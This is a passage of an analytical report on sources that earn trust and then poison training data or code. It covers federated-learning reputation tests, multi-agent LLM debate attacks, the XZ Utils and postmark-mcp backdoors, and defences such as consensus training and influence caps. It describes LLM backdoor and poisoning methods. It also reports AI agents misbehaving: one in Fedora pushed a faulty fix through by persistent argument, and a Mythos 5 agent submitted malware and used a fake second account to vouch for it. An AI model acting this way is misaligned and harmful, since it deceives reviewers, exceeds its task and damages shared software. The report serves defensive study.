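The most recent test on a fixed schedule is in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026), where 50 organisations train a model to detect network intrusions. The server compares each update with an average of all the updates, leaving out extreme values, and gives a high mark to an update that points in the same direction as this average. A client's new score is nine tenths of its old score plus one tenth of its latest mark, and the server gives more weight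 to clients with higher scores.

From round 10, a fifth of the clients sent reversed updates, which push the model away from what it should learn. The scores identified them within 15 to 20 rounds. By round 30 the attackers' scores were below 0.3, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Some attackers behaved well around rounds 40 to 50 and their scores rose a little, but the slow average kept the scores from returning to their earlier level.

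However, every client in this test starts with the maximum score of 1, so the attackers gained nothing from their honest rounds. The result measures how fast the score reacts to a late attack, not how much protection an attacker gets from earned trust.

### The scores depend on recognising bad work

The scores fell in these tests because the bad work was detected. In the simulations by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues and by Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, the program has the correct label for each update or chip, and a bad one that is checked counts against its source. Kang and colleagues use separate detection methods, one of which rejects updates that have a negative influence on the model.

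This makes the falling score less impressive than it looks. In both of the earlier federated designs, the server leaves out any update it recognises as bad, so that update does no harm. Harm comes from the updates the server misses, and those don't lower the score. Under Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' rules, an update the server wrongly accepts as good would even earn the attacker points.

Their rewards show how good the detector must be. Let *d* be the chance that the server recognises a bad update. A client that sends bad updates 80 per cent of the time then gains, on average per round and before the system rescales the scores:

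0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × (0.005 × (1 − *d*) − 0.01 × *d*) = 0.005 − 0.012 × *d*

This is positive when *d*, the detection rate, is below about 42 per cent, so a client could turn malicious and its raw score would still rise, though more slowly than an honest client's. The inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' image study caught fewer than 14 per cent of the poisoned images that had correct labels. Inspecting images is different from inspecting model updates, but detection rates below 42 per cent are clearly possible for some kinds of poison.

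A score is still useful when the detector is imperfect, because a few catches can justify excluding a source altogether, including the bad work that the detector would have missed. Suppose the server excludes a client after *k* recognised bad updates. On average, this many get through first:

*k* × (1 − *d*) / *d*

If a contributor is excluded after three catches, an average of three bad updates get through when the detector recognises half of them, and 27 when it recognises one in ten. The formula assumes that updates arrive one at a time, so each catch can affect the next decision. If all the bad items arrive in one batch, as Dana's did, there is no later delivery to block.

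The attacks in these tests were also easy to recognise, because a reversed update points almost directly away from everyone else's, and Rahmati and Rahmati measure direction. A client that trained on Dana's batch, with 190 correct labels and ten wrong ones, would probably send an update much like an honest client's. Rahmati and Rahmati acknowledge that an attacker who knows their rule could build harmful updates that look similar to honest ones. They didn't test backdoors.

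Another problem with their design is that it encrypts the updates so that the server can read only their sum, yet the scores require the server to compare each client's update with the average. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues had already pointed out that a server can't pick out bad updates if it can't see them individually. In their own system, clients pass each update among themselves before one delivers it to the server. The server can then read every update without knowing who made it, and other clients keep the scores.

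The chip simulation involves a subtler change, from one defect in 1,000 to two at most, and the score took a very large number of sales to reflect it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues suggest a larger penalty per defect to speed this up. But in their tests, a penalty setting ten times larger reduced the score of a seller with only one defect in 10,000 to about 0.6 after a million sales, while the smaller setting barely affected it. A penalty large enough to expose a slight change quickly would therefore also lower careful sellers' scores for ordinary faults.

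### How much harm comes before the score falls

The set-ups make it possible to estimate how much bad work the turned participants sent.

| Test | Before the turn | Period after the turn | Bad work sent in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 6 good tasks | 30 tasks | About 24 poisoned tasks |
| Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues | 100 good rounds | 160 rounds, until the score settled | About 130 bad updates |
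| Thottungal Valapu and colleagues | 500,000 sales at the normal defect rate | 500,000 sales | 250 or 500 extra defects per seller |
| Rahmati and Rahmati | 9 good rounds | 15 to 20 rounds, until the scores exposed the attackers | About 60 to 80 reversed updates from ten clients |

The last estimate assumes that the server chose the attackers as often as other clients. But it would have chosen them less often as their scores fell, because 70 per cent of the places in each round go to the clients with the highest scores.

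None of the four papers reports what this work did to the model, or to the chips' buyers, while the score was falling. Kang and colleagues measured damage, but only from clients that were malicious throughout. Their model learned to read handwritten digits from ten clients, four of which had poor data. With two attackers who had changed 90 per cent of their labels, accuracy was 76.12 per cent, 7.7 per cent lower than with one attacker.

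Excluding clients below a minimum score improved accuracy, and the three scoring schemes performed equally well once that minimum was above 0.45. New clients start at 0.5, so a minimum of 0.45 would not exclude a client with a good record until it had lost everything it had gained and a little more. A higher minimum would exclude such a client sooner, but one above 0.5 would also exclude new clients.

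Rahmati and Rahmati report the accuracy of the finished model. With 30 per cent of clients sending reversed updates, it detected intrusions with 95.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.8 per cent when nobody attacked. With 40 per cent attackers, accuracy stayed above 94 per cent, but fell to 52.3 per cent with simple averaging. These are good results, but they don't measure how well the model worked between rounds 10 and 30, and 100 rounds of training leave plenty of time for honest updates to repair early damage.

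The server in that design never rejects an update. It weights each update by a score based on the client's earlier behaviour and adjusts that score afterwards, so the first bad update counts as much as an honest one. An update that had nothing in common with the others would get a mark of zero, and the client would need to send seven of these before its score fell below half. A perfectly reversed update would get −1, so three would be enough. The server uses only 20 of the 50 clients in each round, so either drop would take more rounds than updates.

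Reputation also gives limited protection in Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' system. The server may discard an update unread if the client delivering it has a low score, but it never does so for clients at 0.5 or above, and it discards only half of the updates from clients at zero. Over 500 rounds, clients produced about 4,000 bad updates. The server discarded 2,831 updates because of low scores, and about 80 per cent of these were bad once the system had settled. Reputation therefore stopped at most about 2,300 bad updates, and at least 1,700 got through unless they were detected individually.

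### Attackers that play against the trust rule

In all four tests, the attackers turned malicious at a time the researchers had fixed, regardless of their scores. So did the alternating attackers that Usman and Lee simulated in 2025. Two papers from 2026 examined attackers that exploit the way a system builds trust. Both papers are about groups of AI agents that answer questions together, and neither involves training data. Harm is easier to measure in these groups because researchers can count wrong answers.

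In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), small groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. One agent is an attacker that argues for a wrong answer and never changes it. The researchers measured the attacker's success as the share of cases in which an honest agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. They counted only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker present.

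The system first asks every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers. An agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so one that answers eight correctly gets 0.8² = 0.64. The system then freezes the weights and shows them to the agents, with instructions to follow the agents with high weights instead of a simple majority. This defence worked well against an attacker that also gave wrong answers in the warm-up, but failed badly against one that answered the warm-up questions correctly and attacked afterwards.

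The table shows the attackers' success rates for groups built on five different models.

| Model | No trust weights | Frozen weights, attacker dishonest throughout | Frozen weights, attacker honest in warm-up | Attacker honest in warm-up, weights updated later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
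| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

The frozen weights made the groups much easier to fool than having no defence. With GPT-OSS 120B, they raised the attacker's success rate from 9 to 95 per cent. An attacker that answers all ten warm-up questions correctly gets the maximum weight of 1, more than an honest agent that makes a mistake or two. Similarly, among the phishing volunteers, Dana scored higher than an honest contributor who occasionally mislabelled an email.

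The last column shows the results when the system kept marking the agents' answers on a random 20 per cent of the later questions and adjusting the weights. The attacker couldn't predict which questions would be marked. This lowered the attacker's success rate for every model, but on average it only brought the groups back to where they would have been without trust weights. Three of the five groups were still worse off than that.

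Whether trust weights help therefore depends on the kind of attacker. Even with continued checks, the average group gained nothing from the weights against an attacker that prepared for the warm-up. Against a careless attacker, the frozen weights cut the success rate by about two thirds. Abedini and colleagues point out that their setup is a worst case, because the attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up.

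Abedini and colleagues also tried a version with no warm-up, in which every agent starts with a weight of 0.5 and the system checks 20 per cent of questions from the start. When the attacker was dishonest throughout, this version reduced its success rate for four of the five models but increased it for MiniMax M2.5, from 10 to 16 per cent. They consider this version naturally resistant to the warm-up trick. But an attacker could still answer honestly for the first 30 questions to raise its weight, and they didn't test that.

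Random checks can also miss an attack on a single question. Any given question has an 80 per cent chance of going unchecked, and ten in a row have an 11 per cent chance. When a check does catch a wrong answer, it lowers the weight only part of the way. Abedini and colleagues mention a harder case, in which an attacker wants to influence only certain decisions that the test questions don't cover, and so could answer every test question correctly. This is the closest equivalent to a backdoor, which ordinary test data can't expose.

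A company could face a similar problem if it tests its annotators on items with known answers when it hires them, then uses those results to weight their votes for years. But annotators usually label separately, so they can't talk each other out of a correct answer. An annotator with an inflated weight would change the result only when the vote was close, so the success rates in the table probably overstate the danger for labelling.

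### Checking each answer as well as the record

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that examines each new answer before it considers the agent's history. Ten agents answer the same question separately, and the system combines their answers. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and a second model looks for signs of manipulation. If the two models flag an answer, it loses almost all its weight, however good the agent's record is.

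Three of the ten agents were malicious, and in two of the seven kinds of attack they behaved honestly for the first 30 of 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues call one of these attacks "on-off", but once it starts, all three agents attack on every remaining task, which makes it a simple case of trust grooming. In the other, only some of the three attack at any one time, and the researchers choose which ones based on the current state of MiniRep, so it is a harder test for MiniRep than for the older methods in the comparison.

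The researchers tried these two attacks on programming tasks, each with four different choices of malicious agents. MiniRep solved between 79 and 83 of the 100 tasks, and the best of seven other methods solved between 78 and 82. MiniRep beat the best rival in five of the eight comparisons, tied in two and lost one, 79 to 82. Differences of at most three tasks are too small to show that MiniRep resists turned agents better. The comparison is somewhat harsh on MiniRep, though, because the best rival varied from case to case.

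All the methods did well because each ran the candidate programs on the examples in the task description, a check that has little to do with reputation. This check counted for up to 2 of a possible 3.5 points, while the agents' weighted votes counted for at most 1.25. A program that failed the examples was therefore unlikely to win, even if it came from an agent with an excellent record.

MiniRep had a clearer lead in mathematics, where no such examples exist. Across all seven kinds of attack, it got 61.95 per cent of answers right, compared with 54.37 per cent for the best rival, the Beta score. But most of this lead came from choosing better answers in general. MiniRep was already ahead with no attackers, at 66.75 per cent, and the attacks lowered its accuracy by 4.80 percentage points, compared with only 0.88 for the Beta score. In a third set of tasks, labelling the emotions in short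 texts, the attacks lowered accuracy by 0.59 points for MiniRep, 1.91 for the Beta score and 7.79 for a simple majority vote.

Two features of the test favour MiniRep. Zhang and colleagues trained its two checking models on five of the seven kinds of attack, including both in which agents turn malicious, although they used different tasks for training and testing. They also let the system flag at most three valid answers per task, which is exactly the number of malicious agents, and a defender outside a laboratory wouldn't know that number.

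Zhang and colleagues measure harm more carefully than the earlier researchers. They run each experiment twice on the same saved answers, with and without the attack, so they can count the tasks on which the attack made the result worse, even if it improved others. Their scores for the turned agents are less informative because they are totals for all 100 tasks, including the 30 before the turn.

The same method would suit an experiment on training data, comparing a model trained on a contributor's payload with one trained without it. The contributor would need to attack once and then leave, but no participant who turned malicious in these experiments did that.

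In that situation, the score's fall after the attack doesn't affect the model, and the outcome depends on the check each batch gets on arrival. A check like MiniRep's could help with Dana's ten emails, because their labels were plainly wrong. It would help much less against clean-label poison, which has no wrong labels to find.

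## Has it happened, and what is different when the payload is data?

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a long-trusted source deliberately poisoned a model's training data. Five cases come close, two involving data and three involving software code.

| Case | Payload | Standing beforehand | How it differs from trust grooming with training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky allegations, reported in 2015 | Data | A respected antivirus company | The company's founder denied it |
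| Stack Overflow protests, 2024 | Data | Contributors with popular answers | They protested openly and had not planned it |
| XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024 | Code | More than two years of useful work | The payload was code |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Code | Fifteen clean versions | The payload was code, and the developer may not have planned it from the start |
| Fedora, 2026 | Code and bug reports | An account with ten years of history | Someone else may have taken over the account |

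The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outsiders discovered the attacks through XZ Utils and postmark-mcp because anyone could download those packages and examine them, but few companies publish their training data. A company that found ten wrong labels from a trusted contributor could easily attribute them to carelessness, and one that suspected an attack would have little reason to announce it.

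### Two cases that involve data

In 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of sabotaging competitors by tricking their products into treating harmless files as malicious, and of choosing its targets partly to gain market share. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had earlier said that unknown parties had tried to cause such false alarms, but would not comment on whether Kaspersky was responsible. The founder, Eugene Kaspersky, posted a long denial, as Krebs on Security (2015) noted.

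If the allegations are true, a company with 400 million users and a strong reputation for research used its standing to spread false data among firms that relied on it. There is no sign that it built that reputation in order to do this. The allegations are also about what antivirus products detected, and nobody has shown that the false data entered a training set.

The second case certainly involved text that AI companies use for training, but the people behind it acted openly. In 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some contributors protested by defacing their own answers. According to ITPro, one user said they had replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message, and that moderators had restored the answers within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said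 on Reddit* describes longtime users of online forums who rewrote old posts as gibberish, with little effect.

These people built up a good record, then used their right to change data the site had already accepted. But they had contributed in good faith and decided to protest only later. The moderators' quick response shows that they can spot a protest message in a popular answer, which is much easier than spotting one altered line in a code sample. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes other activists who put misleading text or altered images online for AI companies to collect, which doesn't require a clean record.

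### XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils is the clearest known case of someone earning trust in order to abuse it. XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, and many Linux systems use its library, liblzma, in the background. Lasse Collin had maintained the project for more than a decade as an unpaid hobby.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch on 29 October 2021. More useful patches followed, and Collin began adding them to the code in early 2022. That April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be accepted. Someone called Dennis Ens joined in, and both urged Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much time and care he could give the project, and on 29 June he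 called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and on 18 March 2023 they published their first release.

Dana could only do good work and wait for the volunteers to promote her, but in this case the attacker seems to have pushed for the promotion too. The accounts that pressed Collin probably used invented names, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct links between those accounts and the attacker.

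Jia Tan waited another 14 months after the promotion, about as long as it had taken to earn it, and spent part of that time preparing. They redirected bug reports from Google's automated testing service to themselves and moved the project's website to pages they controlled. In June 2023 a person called Hans Jansen, who seems to have no other online presence, contributed a feature that the backdoor later relied on. The feature also made the software slightly faster, and nobody knows whether Jansen meant it as an honest improvement. An attacker may therefore have good reason to wait long after a project trusts them, and some of what they contribute in that time may be harmful.

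On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor to the project, hidden in files for testing the software, and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious change a month earlier, to 22 January. The attack also needed a build script to extract the hidden code. Jia Tan put that script only in the release package, so someone reading the project's public repository would not have seen it. On the systems it targeted, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a computer remotely, without logging in.

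Two deadlines seem to have affected the timing of the attack. Przymus and Durieux note that it came shortly before planned releases of Red Hat and Debian, two major versions of Linux. On 29 February, a developer also proposed a change to another program that would have stopped SSH from loading liblzma. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried. An attacker who waits a long time risks changes like this.

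Debian added the new version to its development branches, and Red Hat shipped it in test versions of Fedora. In early March a tool that checks programs for memory errors began reporting problems in liblzma. Jia Tan published what they described as a fix, then on 9 March released version 5.6.1, which contained an updated backdoor. On 25 March Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt that version.

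Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor by chance three days later. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that the memory checker was reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ Utils, warned Debian privately on 28 March and told the public the next day. The malicious release had been out for 33 days, after almost 28 months of preparation. Przymus and Durieux believe the backdoor never got beyond test versions of Linux and that nobody used it.

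They also found that only eight of Jia Tan's commits, or recorded changes, in those years were malicious. Most of the lines Jia Tan changed were in documentation and translations, apparently with help from automatic tools. That work took little effort and attracted little scrutiny, but it helped Jia Tan earn the right to change code and publish releases. Some privileges, such as Wikipedia's exemption for redirects, avoid this problem by covering only the kind of work that earned them.

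Looking back, Przymus and Durieux find a few suspicious signs, such as how much time Jia Tan put in and how quickly their expertise grew. They conclude that a keen, skilled volunteer would often look the same.

### postmark-mcp

The postmark-mcp case is simpler, and it is less clear that the attacker planned it from the start. MCP servers are programs that let an AI assistant use other software. This one let assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. A developer published it on npm, a public registry of software packages. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

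Koi, the security company that discovered the change, estimated that the package was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, so 1,500 a week can't have been normal for long. The real number of leaked emails may have been much lower.

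Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor. Koi is less sure of the motive, because the developer used their real name and had a history of legitimate projects. The developer might have planned the theft from the start, or run into money trouble or accepted a bribe later. Fifteen versions don't necessarily mean a long clean phase, since a developer can publish several in a day.

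Users trusted the package partly because the developer had copied Postmark's official code and used its name, although Postmark had never published the tool on npm. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites the package as evidence that attackers already exploit trust in this way. The package fits the definition of a rug pull well, but it is weaker evidence than XZ Utils that anyone will spend years earning trust first.

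### The Fedora account

In the case of Fedora, a free version of Linux, the good record was real, but the person who earned it may not have been responsible for what followed. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the Linux news site LWN, traces one contributor's activity in the project's bug tracker back to at least 2016. On 7 April 2026 the account began changing the priority of a bug for no apparent reason. Fifty days later Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, raised the alarm. By then an AI agent seemed to be running the account. It had taken over dozens of bug reports that it could not resolve, and closed others with plausible but unhelpful comments.

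The agent had also sent a faulty fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept justifying the fix until the maintainer gave in and accepted it. The Anaconda team later reversed it, but two related changes had already gone out in version 45.5, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

The account's owner told Williamson that someone had stolen their credentials. Williamson had doubts, because the messages didn't read like the owner's earlier ones and the GitHub account the owner now gave as theirs was an hour old. Nothing the agent did looked plainly malicious, and its purpose is still unknown.

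The account's long history probably helped less than it first appears. It gave the agent the right to reassign and close bugs, but the faulty fix came from a separate GitHub account and was accepted through persistent argument. If someone did steal the account, the theft also left signs that Williamson could check, such as the different writing style.

### What changes when the payload is data

Anyone who compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp could see that a new line copied emails to a stranger. Poisoned data can be much harder to recognise, because an example doesn't have to contain the behaviour it teaches. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues trained language models to learn a behaviour that appeared nowhere in their training text. They propose this as a way for dataset owners to show that someone trained on their data, but the same method could hide a payload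 from a reviewer who reads every example. Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which taught a model to answer in German, would also have passed such a review.

Reading code is not a complete defence either. In XZ Utils, Jia Tan hid the payload in compressed test files, the part of the software that most resembled data. The project's notes described them as having no source more readable than the files themselves. Such files are common in compression projects, and reviewers had little reason to examine them closely.

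Programmers can also build a program from its public source code and compare the result with the published version, but this kind of check works less well for data. For XZ Utils, a comparison could have revealed the extra script in the release package, although release packages often contain legitimate extra files. After the discovery, Arch Linux, another version of Linux, started building XZ Utils directly from the public repository. A comparison can reveal that someone has altered an existing dataset, but it can't show whether a contributor's new batch is poisoned, because there is no original to compare it with. Repeating the training doesn't help, since a second model trained on the same poisoned data will probably have the same backdoor.

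Software backdoors can also cause symptoms. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it slowed down logins. A backdoor in a model only changes the values of some parameters, so it adds no computation and causes no similar delay. Nobody can yet read those values reliably enough to rule out a backdoor. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, showed in July 2026 that fine-tuning an open model on ten poisoned examples could make it reliably write code with a flaw that would let attackers take over a machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. But Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning process, and a contributor whose examples are mixed with thousands of other people's may need more than ten.

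Defenders have more time when the payload is data. The postmark-mcp backdoor could start copying emails as soon as someone installed the new version. Dana's ten emails do nothing until a company retrains its filter, so the volunteers can prevent any harm by deleting them before then. A poisoned mail filter is also less dangerous in itself than a hole in SSH, because it can only let messages through. This difference matters less when the poisoned model runs an agent that can send payments or change files.

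After training, the advantage reverses, because compromised software is easier to remove than the effect of poisoned data on a model. Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils the day Freund warned it. It also paused its build system and reinstalled the machines in case the backdoor had spread, but nobody had to rewrite the rest of Linux. Withdrawing a package isn't always enough. Installed copies of postmark-mcp kept forwarding emails after its developer deleted it from npm, though each user could stop the leak by uninstalling the program.

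A company can't fix a backdoored model by uninstalling a single file. It can try to remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean data. This greatly weakened the backdoors in some of Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the researchers knew what to correct. However, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work in which later safety training on clean data did not reliably remove a backdoor. Retraining without the poisoned data is safer. This might take an hour for a small mail filter, but for a large language model it could mean repeating months of work.

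The company must also know which data to leave out. In XZ Utils, Collin reviewed almost three years of Jia Tan's changes to find the eight malicious ones. The project also removed the feature that Jansen had contributed, to make the code easier to maintain. The volunteers could reread all of Dana's 10,400 emails in about 87 hours and find ten wrong labels. If her payload had been correctly labelled poison, they might reread everything and still not know which emails to remove. They would then have to throw out all her work, including the good emails.

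Copies of poisoned data are also harder to trace than copies of bad software. Linux distributions list the packages they include, so they could quickly find out who had the bad version of XZ Utils. People who build datasets often merge, shorten and reformat examples from older ones, and a copied email may not carry Dana's name or the date she sent it. Someone could also use a poisoned model to write training examples for a new model. Those examples would include none of Dana's emails but might still pass on what the emails taught, as Clarke and colleagues' number lists did. Without a record of where each example came from, the volunteers can't warn everyone who has a copy.

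### How trust passes along the supply chain

Most people whose computers loaded liblzma had never heard of Jia Tan. SSH doesn't need the library, but some Linux distributions had modified SSH to work with systemd, the program that starts and stops other programs, and systemd loaded liblzma. The users trusted the distribution, the distribution trusted Collin's project, and Collin trusted Jia Tan. Collin, an overworked volunteer, was the only one with any real chance to assess the newcomer.

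The same thing can happen with data. A 2010 experiment that Kaspersky publicised, five years before the allegations against it, shows how quickly a false label can spread. According to Krebs on Security, a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts, that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other security companies had declared all ten files dangerous, apparently copying Kaspersky's verdict without checking the files.

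This copying makes a mistake look better supported as it spreads. Another company counting the verdicts could have seen 15 companies agreeing, all based on one false verdict. A pipeline that labels malware by majority vote would accept the false label with high confidence. It would be safer to count a company's verdict only if that company had examined the file itself, but the list of verdicts doesn't show who did.

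*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes a similar chain in research. An attacker downloads a dataset from an open data platform, changes it to support a false conclusion and uploads the altered copy. Honest scientists' AI agents find and analyse the copy, and the scientists publish the false result under their own names. The attacker doesn't need a good record, because the scientists' reputations make the result credible. This is a threat model, not a report of a real attack, but people already do each of these steps.

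Developers who collect training data from the web often trust sources that nobody has assessed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors in AI, warns that the training process relies on its sources being legitimate and stable. An attacker can exploit this by buying an expired domain. In the phishing example, someone did at least assess Dana, though the companies that use her emails did not.

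### Cheaper contributors and quicker attacks

AI could make a clean record much easier to build. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the effort needed for attacks like the one on XZ Utils, where the attacker already seems to have used automatic tools for translation and proofreading. The programming site FastCode raised a similar concern in 2025, asking how volunteer maintainers could tell a helpful contributor with months of good work from a persona run by a language model. LWN summarised the argument in *The hidden vulnerabilities of open source (FastCode)*.

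In the phishing example, AI would make it practical for one person to run several contributors at once. If three of them each had Dana's 59 per cent chance of getting a payload past the sample, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, assuming the volunteers didn't connect the three.

An AI agent has used two false identities in a real project, though without building a clean record first. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with full internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The agent mistakenly concluded that infecting a real open-source project would help it finish the exercise. It created a GitHub account and proposed a change containing malware. When a student, Sinan Can Demir, pointed this out, the agent used a second account to vouch for the first. Demir began to doubt his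 judgement, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), but he ran the code in isolation, used Claude to help examine it and confirmed it was malicious. The project rejected the change.

The episode lasted only about three days, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent could keep up a false identity for a year. But it shows that an agent can invent a supporter to pressure a reviewer, as Jia Tan's apparent helpers did in 2022. It also shows that the same technology helps defenders. If a language model can label 200 emails a week for Dana, another can read all 200 for the volunteers, although it may miss poison that doesn't look wrong.

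Quicker attacks than trust grooming often work, so it isn't the obvious choice even when labour is cheap. The XZ attacker spent more than two years on a backdoor that lasted 33 days and, as far as anyone knows, was never used. Many attackers instead steal the credentials that a trusted developer uses to publish releases, as LWN has reported, and immediately benefit from the reputation that developer built over years. With chatbots that learn from their users, an attacker might not need a reputation. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI, warns that people could coax a chatbot into biased answers and then rate those answers highly, so that later training reinforces them.

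Stolen accounts and patient impostors also need different defences. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, makes an account harder to steal. Fedora's developers discussed making one compulsory after the XZ attack, but by the time of the 2026 incident they had only recommended it for contributors with especially broad rights. Even a requirement would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was using their own account.

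## How can a pipeline limit the harm a trusted source can do?

Some attackers, like Jia Tan, will earn trust however carefully a pipeline grants it, so the pipeline needs limits that apply even to trusted sources. It may use a source's record to decide whether to use its data, but it should always cap how much any one source can change.

The phishing dataset had no such ceiling. Nothing in the companies' training limited what Dana's unread emails could teach a filter.

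### Inspection floors and caps

The simplest limit is a minimum inspection rate that applies to everyone. The volunteers already read ten emails from every trusted batch, but that is too few. To raise the chance of finding at least one of Dana's ten false labels from 41 to 90 per cent, they would have to read 40 of the 200 emails. At half a minute each, that takes 20 minutes a week per trusted contributor, compared with 5 under light review and 100 under full review.

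A minimum level of review helps only against poison that reviewers can recognise. Clean-label poison needs slow scrutiny, and *SAGE* describes the cost of this as rising in proportion to the number of examples checked. Few volunteer projects could afford that for 40 emails per person per week.

Operators can also cap the share of the dataset that comes from any one source. This works against attackers who need to poison a large share of the data, but it does much less against backdoors, which may need only a small, fairly fixed number of documents regardless of the dataset's size. In a dataset of a million documents, a 1 per cent cap still lets one source supply 10,000. Limiting each source to 100 documents, the number that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, would require a cap of 0.01 per cent and at least 10,000 sources.

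A cap also excludes good contributions. If the volunteers had accepted only 50 emails a week from Dana, they would have lost 7,800 of her 10,400 good ones and could still have accepted all ten bad ones.

### Agreement between independent sources

The volunteers could instead ask a second contributor to label Dana's emails without seeing her labels, and accept only the labels that match. Her ten false labels would be rejected unless the second person was careless or working with her. This doubles the labelling work, and it doesn't stop clean-label poison, because an honest second labeller would agree with the correct label.

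In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) compare what a language model learns from each source's data, which can expose poison that looks harmless when read. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each source's data and call each copy a teacher. The teachers then answer the training prompts together, one token at a time, and the method keeps only what they agree on. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the agreed answers.

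Narang and colleagues' simplest rule takes the lowest probability any teacher gives each word, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one teacher gives a word a probability of 0.9 because its source planted that word, and another gives it 0.02, the rule uses 0.02 before rescaling. Averaging would give 0.46, so the planted word would still appear often. A stricter rule starts from the base model's prediction and changes it only where every teacher has moved in the same direction.

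In one test, two sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different odd word. The final model used the marker that introduces the joke in 94 per cent of its answers and never used either odd word. In another test, four teachers all learned to recognise what users were asking for, and up to three of them also trained on bad medical advice. The final models recognised 86 to 88 per cent of requests correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the base model, and 2.5 to 5 per cent of their medical answers were bad.

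A single clean teacher blocked the other three because the minimum rule required all four to agree. That rule also discards useful lessons that any one teacher lacks. When only three of the four taught the joke, the minimum rule lost it completely, while a rule that needed three supporters kept it in 104 of 128 answers. But in the medical test, a three-supporter rule gave 36 bad answers out of 80 when three teachers had trained on bad advice.

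Requiring other sources to confirm a lesson helps against trust grooming because a contributor's year of good data adds no support for the payload. But it disadvantages contributors with unusual data. Some of Dana's early emails were of kinds the dataset lacked, so no other source would confirm their lessons.

The method also depends on the sources being separate. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one actor posing as several sources could manufacture agreement, and they didn't test sources that adapt to the rule. They also built all the datasets themselves, so the tests don't show how much independently collected data would differ.

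### Influence that a source has to earn

A fixed cap on influence is the same for a newcomer and a contributor of ten years. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a cap that rises only with the help a source has already given. They designed it for recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like. Sellers have a motive to plant false ratings in these systems.

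Suppose such a system predicts how much Tom will like a film, and Rita rates the film before he sees it.

1. Rita's rating moves the prediction for Tom.
2. Tom watches the film and gives his own rating.
3. The system works out whether Rita's rating moved the prediction towards Tom's or away from it, and adds the difference to her balance or subtracts it.
4. Her balance limits how far her next rating can move a prediction.

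Under the rule for the last step, Rita's next rating can do no more harm than her balance plus a small starting allowance. If her ratings have removed 3 points of error in total and the allowance is 0.1, her next rating can add at most 3.1 points. If she uses all of that to mislead Tom, she has no influence left, and over the whole period she has made his predictions worse by 0.1 points.

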